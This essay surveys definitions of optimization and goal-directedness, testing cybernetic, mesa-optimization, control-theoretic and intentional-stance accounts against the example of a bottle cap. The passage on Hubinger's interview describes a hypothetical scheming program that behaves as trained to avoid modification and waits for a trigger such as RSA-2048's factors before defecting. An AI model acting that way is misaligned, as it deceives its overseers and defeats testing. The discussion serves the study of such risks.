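In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behavior using only an object's inputs and outputs. Behavior is active if the object supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as when a bird soars on moving air. Only active behavior can be purposeful, meaning that an observer may interpret it as directed toward some final condition. They also wrote that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the object's course. They counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful. They excluded clocks, because the hands aren't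 heading for any final position, and guns, because people can fire them at random as easily as at a target.

A bottle cap fails the first requirement because it supplies no energy. It would also fail the feedback requirement, because it does not respond to any signal about the water. The ball in the valley gets its energy from outside, so this account excludes both the valley and the cap, whereas Flint's account treats them differently.

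Later writers, many of them philosophers of biology, asked what a falcon chasing its prey has in common with a heat-seeking missile, and answered with two other conditions. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, traces them through the work of Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) and Ernest Nagel (1961), among others. A system is *plastic* if it achieves an outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances within some range and so stays on course. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate.

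Tipping the bottle over is not a disturbance in Tugby's sense, because the water stays in without any compensating change in the cap. Unscrewing the cap is a disturbance, but the cap does nothing to compensate for it. The cap isn't persistent, because there is no disturbance that it overcomes by adjusting.

Describing the system in terms of forces gives a less clear result. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls behavior persistent if restoring forces eventually balance the forces that deflect a system from its goal. When a capped bottle lies on its side, the water pushes on the cap and the cap pushes back equally hard. One could call this a balance of deflecting and restoring forces, though that stretches the word "restoring", because the cap keeps water in but never brings any back.

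Nagel had a further condition that would address this reading. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) explains that Nagel followed Sommerhoff in requiring "orthogonality", roughly that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. The condition was meant to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, because simple physical law fully explains the marble's behavior. It also seems to exclude the cap, because the cap's push on the water follows directly from the water's push on the cap.

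However, orthogonality is hard to state. Bedau describes a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature. Temperature and gravity are independent variables, but the pendulum is no more goal-directed than an ordinary one. Requiring two independent *restoring* forces still does not exclude all pendulums, because gravity and magnetism both restore a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the restoring forces to be independent of the deflecting ones excludes the pendulums, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep blood at about 90% water, because in a healthy animal their activity matches whatever has disturbed the balance.

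These philosophers worried mostly about marbles and pendulums, which return to a resting state, and much less about rigid barriers. In *Teleology* (2024), Tugby mentions coat pegs and fridge magnets as things that have functions when people use them but are too simple to have goals of their own. Similarly, Okasha says it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. A bottle cap fits easily among these things that have a function but no goal.

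Flint accepts as an optimizing system the marble that Nagel tried to exclude. This has some precedent. Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes Nagel's reminder that people regarded even falling bodies as goal-directed before Newton, and reclassified them as they learned more physics.

### Dovetail's description of the problem

In 2026 Dovetail's wiki still lists the bottle cap among its difficult cases. Altair, in *About this wiki*, says that he wrote all of it when the wiki began, and that readers should take its statements about optimization as opinion. The entry *Defining optimization* attributes the difficulty to small changes that have large effects. Without a cap, the water could end up almost anywhere. Adding one confines the water to the bottle, which drastically shrinks the set of states the system can reach, but nobody would say that this adds an optimizer.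 The entry also says that a capped bottle sitting still is not an optimizing system.

Dovetail's *Optimization* contributes to the difficulty by introducing optimization with the short description that it "steers the future into a smaller region of the state-space". Putting a cap on a bottle seems to do that, but the region is smaller only compared with what an open bottle would have allowed. Read this way, the description brings back the counterfactual comparison that made the cap look like an optimizer.

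The same page also defines an optimizing system more strictly, as one whose state moves up some given ranking over time. If we rank the ten-parcel bottle's states by how many parcels are inside, the capped bottle never moves up. It stays level for long stretches and occasionally drops when a parcel leaks out. The bottle with the helper moves up whenever the helper puts back more parcels than have escaped.

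## The view that an optimizer must search inside itself

Unlike Flint's definition, which depends on where a system ends up, the *internal-search definition* of Hubinger and colleagues depends on how the system gets there. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. They describe being an optimizer as a property of a system's internal structure, meaning the algorithm it physically runs, and not of its input-output behavior.

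A chess program that generates moves, scores the resulting positions and plays the best move meets the definition. A bottle cap doesn't, because it runs no algorithm and only its designer did any searching. Hubinger and colleagues apply the same test to neural networks. Training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the finished classifier generally doesn't optimize anything itself. If training produces a network that runs a search, they call it a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" being a proposed opposite of "meta").

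They also considered inferring an objective from a system's behavior. Arguably every object has such a "behavioral objective", including bricks and bottle caps. But the cap's might just be a function that equals 1 if the cap does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. The cap maximizes that function in every situation, so knowing the function is useless.

### Why behavior is not enough

Filan interviewed Hubinger about the definition in 2021 on the podcast AXRP. Hubinger mainly argued that people who see only a system's behavior often can't tell what produces it. Suppose engineers train two programs on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit, and the programs behave identically. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, one program might head for the exit and the other for the arrow.

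A scheming program would be harder still to catch. Hubinger described one that aims for the arrow but has worked out that its trainers will modify it unless it goes to the exit. It therefore goes to the exit until it finds evidence that training is over. In an example Hubinger took from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that evidence is the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had factored. The program could easily check the factors if it were shown them, but testers can't stage that situation because they don't have them.

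The same problem could arise with a bottle. A stopper with a computer in it might keep the bottle sealed only because it had calculated that its owner would otherwise throw it away before it could do something worse. Until the stopper acted, the water would behave exactly as it would under an ordinary cap. The two bottles would get the same counterfactual score, and neither would recover any water that had left, so someone would have to open up the stopper to tell them apart.

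People can also inspect a system's structure before they run it, which is what Filan wanted. His example of a recognizable optimizer was gradient ascent, because anyone who reads the code can tell that each step slightly improves the objective. Filan still endorsed his post when he later reviewed it, and said it reflected the view that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. He thought he had mainly contributed by asking for a definition based on such facts. He still knew of no adequate one, although Hubinger and colleagues had already published theirs.

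In the AXRP interview, Filan pointed out that training mostly selects networks for their behavior, so their behavior might be easier to predict than their internals. Hubinger agreed that training selects for behavior, but replied that when several networks behave equally well in training, the result depends on which internals training favors. For example, a search can give the same answers as a lookup table, which is faster but far larger because it lists a response to every situation. Hubinger expected training to favor compact solutions, and therefore search, but admitted having no strong results to support this.

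Filan then asked whether a table that copied a dangerous search would be just as dangerous. Hubinger thought training was very unlikely to produce one, since the table would have to contain the results of searches for situations that never came up in training. That may well be right, but it is a claim about which systems will exist. If somebody built the table, the definition would count only the search as an optimizer, even though both would do the same damage.

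### Selection and control

Demski objected that the internal-search definition leaves out too much. *Selection vs Control* divides what people call optimization into two kinds. *Selection* means trying out options and keeping the best. Simulated annealing, a standard optimization algorithm, constructs a candidate solution, evaluates it, and tries again. A bad candidate does no harm beyond the time it takes, because only the final output matters. *Control* means acting once, guided by feedback. A heat-seeking missile flies only one path, correcting its course according to what its sensors detect, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

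Success is easier to measure for selection than for control, because a selection algorithm already contains the options and the objective, and people can compare its output with a random candidate. For control, the paths not taken are only counterfactual, so whoever measures success has to choose a baseline and may also have to guess the objective, as with the bottle cap's score.

The internal-search definition covers only selection. Demski shows what this excludes with a series of examples, starting with the bottle cap. The next example, a thermostat, adds feedback. Real thermostats also store a target temperature, but Demski points out that a similar device could work without representing its target in any one place.

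Demski thinks plants are like very complex thermostats. They have no apparent target stored anywhere, yet they achieve complicated things in complicated environments. Hubinger and colleagues had used plants as an example of organisms that aren't "trying" to achieve anything and just follow heuristics that evolution selected in advance.

A guided missile adds a simple model of the world, which it uses to track its target. Demski suspects, but isn't sure, that real missiles steer by explicit formulas and don't compare possible flight paths. If so, a missile represents an objective and calculates how to reach it, but still isn't an optimizer under the definition. A chess program adds search. Playing a game is a control problem, since every move played counts, but the program contains a selection process that examines many possible moves before choosing each one.

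Demski agrees that people worried about hidden objectives needn't worry about bottle caps, but thinks that things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program. The cap doesn't help find that point, because it lacks everything the later examples add. Requiring any one of feedback, a world model or a search would exclude the cap, so the fact that the internal-search definition correctly excludes it is little evidence that search is the right requirement.

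The definition of an optimizer also matters for safety. Demski suggests that a powerful controller with no internal search might still be severely misaligned, though it wouldn't plan a betrayal. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they ultimately worry about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Their definition may therefore be more useful for identifying machines that scheme than for identifying dangerous machines in general.

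Demski also had doubts about his distinction between selection and control. Perfect feedback on each option doesn't separate the two, because many search algorithms work with imperfect scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. A better candidate was that only the end result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. Natural selection is a counterexample, because it clearly involves selection but seems more like the second kind of process. Demski ended up considering whether selection and control are two ways of analyzing things rather than two types of thing.

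A chess program is worth analyzing both as a controller, which does well if it beats real opponents, and as a selector, which does well if it picks good moves according to its own model of the game. A program can do well by one measure and badly by the other. One commenter noted that a system whose model is wrong may fail to optimize anything in its surroundings, even while it searches for the best plan. Such a system meets the internal-search definition without making its intended outcome any more likely. A bottle cap, by contrast, makes an outcome far more likely without any search.

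### Requiring only sensing and acting

A commenter on Filan's post proposed a less demanding test. An optimizer must have some awareness of a system's state, at least two possible behaviors that affect the system, and a connection between the two that tends to increase some objective. A thermostat passes, but the bottle cap fails because it senses nothing and has only one behavior.

Whether a liver counts as an optimizer under this test depends on the objective. A liver senses the state of the blood, so it can count as an optimizer of blood chemistry, but it does not sense a bank account. The commenter added that blood chemistry is a very poor proxy for the bank balance. This result matches Filan's intuition about the liver better than the counterfactual definition does. However, the test then needs a standard for how good a proxy has to be, since most sensors measure one thing to estimate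 another. A thermostat, for instance, measures the temperature at its sensor, which is a good enough guide to the rest of the room.

Bubbles in boiling water, which move toward lower pressure, are a harder case. The commenter would call them optimizers only if someone says they have the "option" of moving in another direction. The commenter was happy to leave this vague, but whether a bubble counts depends on what "option" means. If a bubble has no options because the surrounding pressure determines where it goes, then a thermostat has none either, because its reading determines what it does. If having options only means behaving differently in different conditions, then the bubble has them, and so does Flint's ball in the valley. Even the cap comes close to having them, because it pushes back harder when the water presses harder.

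The test also does not make the distinction Filan needed, between a controller made of fixed responses and one that compares actions by its own metric. Every controller responds to what it observes, so the first kind can pass as easily as the second. The internal-search definition can separate the two if people agree on what a search is.

### What counts as a search

There is no agreed definition of search. *Searching for Search*, a forum post from 2022, observes that people can name clear examples of search but have trouble identifying the general class. *searching for searching for search* (2024) attempts a general definition by comparing three methods: generating random options and pruning them, repeatedly modifying a single option (gradient descent), and starting with all the options and discarding half at each step (binary search). A definition that covers all three has to be very loose.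 It counts as search any process that starts with some sets of options, repeatedly uses them to generate new sets, and ends by choosing an action. The post dismisses this definition as useless because it is too broad to tell anyone what to look for inside a network. It also notes that a thermostat could be described as searching over two options, "up" and "down".

A system can also act on the results of earlier searches. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably relies on heuristics, many of which came from years of working through possible moves with more time. Filan asked Hubinger a related question about people, who often act from habit or instinct. Hubinger replied that people still count as optimizers because they compare strategies and choose among them at least some of the time. On that reading,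 the definition applies to a person as a whole, even when the person is not searching.

The requirement that the system represent its objective explicitly is also hard to apply. On AXRP, Filan described a program by a bad programmer, in which a variable called "my_utility" stands for the longest path through a maze and one called "my_maximizer" minimizes. The program finds the shortest path. Hubinger said its real objective is therefore the negative of the labeled one. But many optimizers fall short of their objectives, and Filan asked how to identify the objective in such cases without either trusting the label or treating whatever the program achieves as its objective. The label can be badly wrong, and relying on what the program achieves means judging by behavior again. Hubinger answered that the definition is only for systems that have a fairly coherent objective and search process, and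 that many systems don't.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that looking inside a system can determine its goal, because very different internals can serve the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese might only be aware of searching for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This experiment provides little evidence about search, because the networks only had to sort data points into two groups. The mouse is a better objection, but it mainly concerns what a system is optimizing for, and an inspector could still discover that the mouse was searching.

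### Search inside trained networks

In 2021, Hubinger had no idea how many trained networks were mesa-optimizers, because nobody could look inside them well enough to check. Researchers have since found planning inside a few. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had no built-in model of the game. They found internal signals for the direction in which it would later push each box. By altering signals like these, they made it push a box along a longer route in up to 81% of test levels, compared with 4% for random changes at the same layer. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism in a network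 of the same design, and concluded that mesa-optimizers exist. The network extends possible paths from both the boxes and the targets, prunes those that hit obstacles, and uses internal scores to let the strongest path suppress the others. Its training reward deducts 0.1 for every step, but these scores ignore length. The network tends to take short paths only because those connect first.

This shows that a trained network can come close to meeting the internal-search definition, but it does not supply the general test that Filan wanted, because the researchers already knew the game and what a plan in it would look like. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found a more limited kind of planning in language models. When a model with 14 billion parameters completes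 "Someone who handles financial records is", an internal feature for "accountant" helps it choose "an" over "a". The model is preparing for a word, which need not involve comparing alternatives. Even where a network does look ahead, its output may not follow the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined a chess network on puzzles where its middle layers found the winning move but its final output was a different, usually quieter, move. The look-ahead was working normally, and steering the network away from its bias toward safe play led it to choose the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

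## The view that an optimizer must respond to the state of what it controls

Demski thought the internal-search definition went too far by excluding thermostats as well as bottle caps. *Selection vs Control* suggests in passing, without proposing a formula, that someone might invent a measure of "control power". It would rate caps very low and rate things that set up feedback loops, as thermostats do, highly, whether or not they search.

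Demski describes control as something people judge from outside, by how effective a controller is. By that standard, a bottle cap controls water very well, so a measure that rates the cap low has to be based on something besides effectiveness. The obvious candidate is whether a thing's behavior depends on the state of what it controls, as a thermostat's does and a cap's does not.

### Shells, walls and feedback

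Cyberneticists drew a similar distinction in the 1950s. An organism has to keep certain variables, such as an animal's temperature and blood volume, within limits despite blows, bites and bad weather. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, W. Ross Ashby (1956) described two extreme ways to do this. One is a passive block, such as a tortoise's shell, a tree's bark or a human skull. A bottle cap also works this way. The other extreme is the defense of a fencer without armor, who watches the opponent, predicts each attack and parries it.

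But Ashby counted both as regulation and thought they were fundamentally the same. On his account, a good regulator stops disturbances from reaching the variable that matters. He imagines choosing between two temperature-controlled water baths after testing both against similar disturbances for a day. The better bath's temperature record gives no information about the disturbances. A cap does well on this test because nobody can tell from the water in a capped bottle whether the bottle fell over.

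Ashby's arithmetic does separate the cap from the fencer. He describes a game in which an opponent picks a disturbance, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. Suppose that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. A photographer whose 20 subjects all need different exposures then needs 20 camera settings to make the negatives equally good. With five settings, there will be at least four different results. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the rule is

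V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. He then allowed for surroundings that absorb some of the variety even when the regulator always makes the same move, which adds a term K:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − K − V(responses)

A cap has only one response, so V(responses) is zero and the cap's whole effect on the water belongs in K. Ashby says that such blocking is occasionally enough for an organism to survive, but that more often the regulator has to vary its responses too.

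Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) call the passive method *buffering* in *Buffering, feedback, feedforward*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web. Their examples include the walls of a heated room and the shock absorbers in a car. They contrast it with feedback, which corrects a deviation after it has happened, and feedforward, which acts before the disturbance has an effect. A thermostat with an outdoor sensor could start heating before the room cooled, but it would overheat the room if someone had just switched on the oven.

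Buffering can be more effective than responding, because feedback acts only after something has gone wrong. The helper beside the open bottle can only put back parcels that have already escaped, while a cap stops most of them from leaving.

Heylighen and Joslyn see a different weakness in buffering: it cannot hold a system away from equilibrium. Insulation alone, however good, can't keep a room warmer than the average temperature outside. A bottle cap that leaks even slightly has the same limit, because it only delays the bottle's emptying.

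### Entropy and mutual information

Turning this distinction into a number requires two quantities from Shannon's theory of information. The first is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty about a system's state. If the state X takes the value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A parcel that is equally likely to be inside or outside the bottle has an entropy of 1 bit. If it is inside with probability 0.9, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it is certainly inside, the entropy is zero. The entropies of independent parcels add. A controller that brings a system from many possible states into a few therefore lowers the system's entropy.

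The second quantity is *mutual information*. If A is the action that a controller takes, then

I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A)

where H(X | A) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains once someone knows the action. Suppose that each of ten parcels is equally likely to be in or out, and a device looks at three of them and brings in any that are outside. Anyone who sees which parcels the device moves can work out where those three were. Their uncertainty falls from 10 bits to 7, so the action and the state share 3 bits. A cap always does the same thing, so observing its action tells nobody anything about the water, and the mutual information is zero.

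A policy (a rule for choosing actions) is *blind* if its actions have no mutual information with the state, and *sighted* otherwise. Control engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop policies. A hand brake is blind because it applies the same force whatever the car is doing.

### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much a controller can gain by looking. Let X be the state before the controller acts and Y the state afterward. Let B be the largest reduction in entropy that any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution. They proved that

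H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A)

Each bit of information about the state can thus improve on the best blind result, B bits, by at most one bit. If a controller removes more than B bits, an observer can therefore infer, without examining its internal workings, that it is getting at least as many bits of information about the state as the excess over B.

Ear plugs and noise-cancelling headphones illustrate the two terms. X is the sound in the room and Y is the sound that reaches the ear. Ear plugs block a lot of noise without sensing it, so their effect belongs entirely to the blind term. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy that cancels it. The sound they play depends closely on the sound in the room, so the two have high mutual information. The headphones can also let voices through while blocking an engine's hum. With the cancelling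 switched off, they are just padded cups that muffle sound much as ear plugs do.

The proof, which Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave in a simpler form, takes only a few steps. Consider all the occasions on which a sighted policy picks one particular action, *a*. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind policy that always picks *a* would do. The only difference is that it starts from a narrower range of states, namely those that lead it to choose *a*. No blind policy can remove more than B bits from any starting distribution, so

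H(Y | *a*) ≥ H(X | *a*) − B

Averaging over the actions gives H(Y | A) ≥ H(X | A) − B. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(Y) ≥ H(X | A) − B. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem.

*Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the theorem, uses a game to show why B has to cover every starting distribution and not just the actual one. A computer holds a secret string of five binary digits, and the player names a string. If the player is right, the computer's string becomes 00000. Otherwise the computer replaces it with a random string other than 00000. Suppose the player knows that the secret string is one of two, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A player who can see which one it is names it and ends with no uncertainty. The best blind player guesses and is wrong half the time, which leaves about 3.5 bits. One bit of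 information therefore makes a difference of about 3.5 bits, which would break the theorem if B covered only this starting distribution. But B also covers the case where a blind player starts out certain of the string and can name it and stay certain, so B is zero. The sighted player removed 1 bit of uncertainty using 1 bit of information, as the theorem allows.

The theorem closely resembles Ashby's law. It can be rearranged as H(Y) ≥ H(X) − B − I(X; A), where B corresponds to K and mutual information replaces the variety of responses. Random moves add variety but no information, and Ashby's entropy version of the law already discounts them.

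### A cap and a device that looks

Suppose each of the ten parcels is equally likely to start inside or outside the bottle, so the 1,024 configurations are equally likely and the entropy is 10 bits. A controller can only leave each parcel where it is or move it across. This is ten copies of Touchette and Lloyd's standard example, in which a controller can flip a single bit or leave it alone.

A perfect cap, which never leaks, leaves everything where it is. Each of the 1,024 configurations is as likely afterward as before, so the cap removes no entropy. No other blind policy does better. For example, moving parcels 1, 4 and 7 across every time turns each configuration into a different one and never merges two into one. Choosing the moves at random can only add uncertainty. Since no blind policy removes entropy from any starting distribution, B is zero.

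A device that detects all ten positions can bring in exactly the parcels that are outside. It always ends with a full bottle, so it removes all 10 bits. Its moves reveal the whole starting configuration, so it also uses 10 bits of information. If the device detects only six parcels and leaves the others alone, it removes 6 bits and uses 6. If it detects all ten but misreads each with probability 0.1, each parcel ends up inside with probability 0.9, and the device removes 5.3 bits and uses 5.3.

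| Controller | Entropy removed | Information used | Information the theorem certifies | The same, if a pump is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cap | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Device that sees all ten parcels | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Device that sees six parcels | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Device that misjudges one parcel in ten | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Pump that always runs | 10 | 0 | (no pump) | 0 |

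Without a pump, this looks like the measure Demski wanted. The cap scores zero, and the others score according to how well they respond to where the parcels are.

The theorem sometimes certifies much less information than a policy uses. In a variant of the string game in *Proof Explained*, a wrong answer leaves the string unchanged, and B is 1 bit. A policy that sees the first four digits and guesses the fifth removes 2.17 bits from a completely random string. The theorem certifies only 1.17 bits of information, although the policy uses 4. If the strings all end in the digit the policy always guesses, the same policy removes 4 bits, and the theorem certifies 3.

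### A pump that does not need to look

Adding a pump that draws every parcel into the bottle, wherever the parcels are, raises B from zero to 10. A policy that always runs the pump turns all 1,024 configurations into one, so it removes 10 bits without any information about the parcels. The theorem then can't show that any controller in this setting uses such information, even the device that sees all ten parcels and carries them in one at a time. That device doesn't use the pump and works exactly as before, but the pump's presence lowers its score from 10 to zero.

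Touchette and Lloyd pointed out this limit in their first paper. A controller that can only flip a digit or leave it alone needs information because neither action merges states. With an action that merged states, it could manage without information. *Proof Explained* interprets the blind term as the part of the reduction that comes from the environment rather than the policy. That interpretation is reasonable when the pump was already part of the bottle and the controller leaves it running, but less convincing when the pump is the controller that people want to assess.

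Flint's definition and a requirement to respond both exclude the cap, though for different reasons, but only the requirement to respond excludes the pump. A bottle with a running pump fills up from any starting configuration and recovers when someone takes a parcel out, so Flint would count it as an optimizing system. But like the ball in the valley, it doesn't respond to anything.

The theorem is most informative when the surroundings work against the controller. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a number *x* between 0 and 1 that changes at each step to *rx*(1 − *x*). With *r* at about 3.78, *x* jumps around erratically. Their controller adjusted *r* slightly whenever *x* came close to a target of about 0.74. They switched it on at step 50, and *x* stayed near the target until they switched it off at step 150, when the erratic jumps returned. At every setting of *r* that the controller used,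 values that start close together tend to move apart, so uncertainty about *x* grows by roughly 0.59 bits a step unless the controller measures *x*. The controller therefore needs at least that much information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. No fixed setting in that range can replace measuring *x*, whereas a bottle cap can hold back water however the water moves.

### Which outcome is wanted

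Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, not whether anybody wants it. Suppose the device with ten sensors is wired backwards, so that it registers parcels inside the bottle as outside and parcels outside as inside. It removes every parcel that was in the bottle and leaves the rest on the table. The bottle always ends up empty, which is as certain as always ending up full. The device removes 10 bits of entropy using 10 bits of information, so it scores as highly under the theorem as the device that works.

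The original leaky model has a similar problem. Ten hours after someone fills the bottle, the parcels' entropy is 0.8 bits if the bottle is capped and 9.3 bits if it is open. After 100 hours, the capped bottle has 4.5 bits, because it may have lost a parcel or two, and the open bottle has less than 0.01 bits, because it is almost certainly empty. If lower entropy alone meant better control, the cap would control the water better than no cap at ten hours but worse at 100.

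Touchette and Lloyd recognized that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy, and called the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control. In the longer paper, they mention the alternative of measuring how far the system's distribution is from a target distribution. In 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail proved a version of the theorem based on this idea.

The new version measures a policy's *loss*, which is zero when outcomes have exactly the distribution someone wants. If that person wants only one outcome, the loss is −log₂ of the probability of getting it, averaged over the starting states. The theorem compares the policy's loss with the lowest loss any blind policy could achieve from the same starting distribution. The difference is at most the mutual information plus a correction term.

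In the fellow's example, a person has to go out on a day when it may rain. The person can take an umbrella, leave it behind, or stay at home, and succeeds only by going out with the umbrella if it rains or without it if it doesn't. If rain is as likely as not, the best blind policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which has a loss of 1 bit. A person who chooses correctly 99% of the time has a loss of only 0.014 bits, an improvement of nearly 0.99 bits. Being right that often requires at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather. The improvement is slightly larger than that minimum, so the theorem would be false without its correction term.

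The original theorem proves nothing in this case. Someone who always stays at home always fails, but because the failure is completely predictable, they remove the full bit of entropy without checking the weather. The person who is right 99% of the time removes only 0.92 bits.

The same thing happens if the ten-parcel bottle has a drain that empties it completely. Opening the drain removes 10 bits blindly, so the original theorem certifies nothing about a device that carries all the parcels in. But the drain is useless if the goal is a full bottle. A blind policy can then do no better than choosing at random which parcels to move, which succeeds once in 1,024 tries and has a loss of 10 bits. The device that sees the parcels has no loss. The correction term disappears for a policy that never fails, so the new theorem certifies the full 10 bits.

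The new theorem also allows goals that are uncertain. A poker player with a fairly strong hand should sometimes raise, sometimes call and sometimes fold, because opponents can exploit predictable play. Low entropy would be a fault in this case. The fellow also gave a way to calculate the best blind loss, provided that some action can reach each wanted outcome. B is harder to calculate because it involves every possible starting distribution.

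None of this resolves the pump example. A pump that draws everything in reaches the wanted outcome every time without observing anything, so the best blind loss is zero. The new theorem, like the old one, therefore certifies no information for any policy.

### Information in an optimal policy

Both theorems concern what a single action reveals about the current state. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, instead asked how much a successful policy reveals about how its world works. Their world has *n* states and *m* possible actions in each, and the probability of moving from one state to another depends on the action. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about these probabilities then learns which policy earns the most reward over time. They proved that learning this policy gives the observer exactly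 *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the world, whatever the rewards are, as long as some states are worth more than others.

With *n* states and *m* actions, there are *mⁿ* policies that pick one action for each state. Swapping the effects of two actions turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another is. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible worlds, and ties are too rare to affect the calculation. Learning which policy is best narrows the possible worlds to 1/*mⁿ* of them, which gives log₂ *mⁿ* = *n* log₂ *m* bits of information. With three states and two actions, that is 3 bits.

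The result depends on the strong assumptions that the policy is exactly optimal, that it sees the complete state, and that the observer has no prior reason to expect one action to work better than another. Harwood and colleagues also make no claim about the form the information takes inside an agent.

If a cap has only one possible action, *m* is 1 and the formula gives zero bits, which seems right. But the formula gives the same answer for every policy in a given world, including one that ignores the state. With three states and two actions, "always do the first" is the best policy in one-eighth of the possible worlds, as is any policy that switches between actions, so learning that either is the best provides 3 bits. The result therefore measures what someone can infer from a policy's success, not how much the policy responds to the state. Someone can similarly infer the width of a bottle's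 neck from the shape of its cap, even though the cap never measured anything, because a designer measured necks and made the cap to fit.

### Scoring control power

A natural candidate for Demski's measure is the amount of information that the goal-based theorem certifies. Caps and ear plugs score zero, and a device with reversed wiring gets no credit for emptying the bottle. But a device that senses and responds can also score zero if some blind method would have worked as well. The score measures how much a task *requires* sensing, given the available actions, whereas Demski wanted to rate the objects themselves.

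Measuring mutual information directly would avoid that problem, but information does not guarantee control. In the gentler string game, a player could see all five digits and then name the string with every digit flipped. The player's answers would all be wrong, even though they would carry 5 bits of information about the string.

Thermostats would also score lower than Demski hoped. A thermostat that only switches the heating on or off has two possible actions, so each decision can carry at most 1 bit about the temperature. More generally, Ashby wrote that a regulator can't regulate beyond its capacity as a channel of communication. A thermostat can accumulate a high score over a winter of decisions, but the score then depends on the length of the period counted.

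Even the cap's score of zero depends on what counts as its action. The action never varies if it is defined as "stay on the bottle", but it varies with the pressure if it is defined as the force the cap exerts on the water. Someone who measured that force would learn something about the water inside. The theorems apply to either description. It is sensible to treat the force as part of the bottle's physics rather than as the cap's response, but someone has to make that choice before calculating the score.

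A score based on information can't distinguish a device that searches for the right moves from one that looks them up in a table. If both use 10 bits of information to remove 10 bits of uncertainty, they get the same score.

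## The view that an optimizer is what is best predicted by its goals

People who play against a chess program rarely know how it works, but they can often guess its next move by assuming that it wants to win. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a thing has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behavior in this way. On the corresponding view of optimizers, a thing optimizes for a goal if people can predict its behavior better by ascribing that goal to it than by using a mechanical description.

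Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, a person uses the thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the *design stance*, a person assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but this method fails if the clock is filled with liquid helium. From the *intentional stance*, a person treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In a typical chess position, this narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones.

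The intentional stance works, at least a little, for clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician described to Dennett as wanting to find the best way to the ground. Dennett therefore had to consider whether his definition excluded anything.

### The lectern

His example was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If correctly predicting a thing's behavior in this way is enough to show that it has beliefs and desires, then everything has them.

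Dennett replied that ascribing a belief and a desire to the lectern doesn't help predict its behavior, because everyone already knew that it would do nothing, and whoever described the belief and desire chose them to fit. With other people, animals and chess programs, people can use the intentional stance to predict things that nobody knew beforehand, and it is often the only practical way to predict them.

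Someone could say that a bottle cap wants the water to stay in and believes that sitting on the neck is the best way to keep it there. From this we can predict that the cap will sit on the neck, which we already knew. The supposed goal doesn't help us predict what the cap does in new situations either, since an unscrewed cap lies on the table and does nothing to keep the water in. Without assuming a goal, we can use the design stance to predict that the cap will seal the bottle, and the physical stance to predict when it will fail, for example because the plastic has melted.

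### Comparing two explanations of the same behavior

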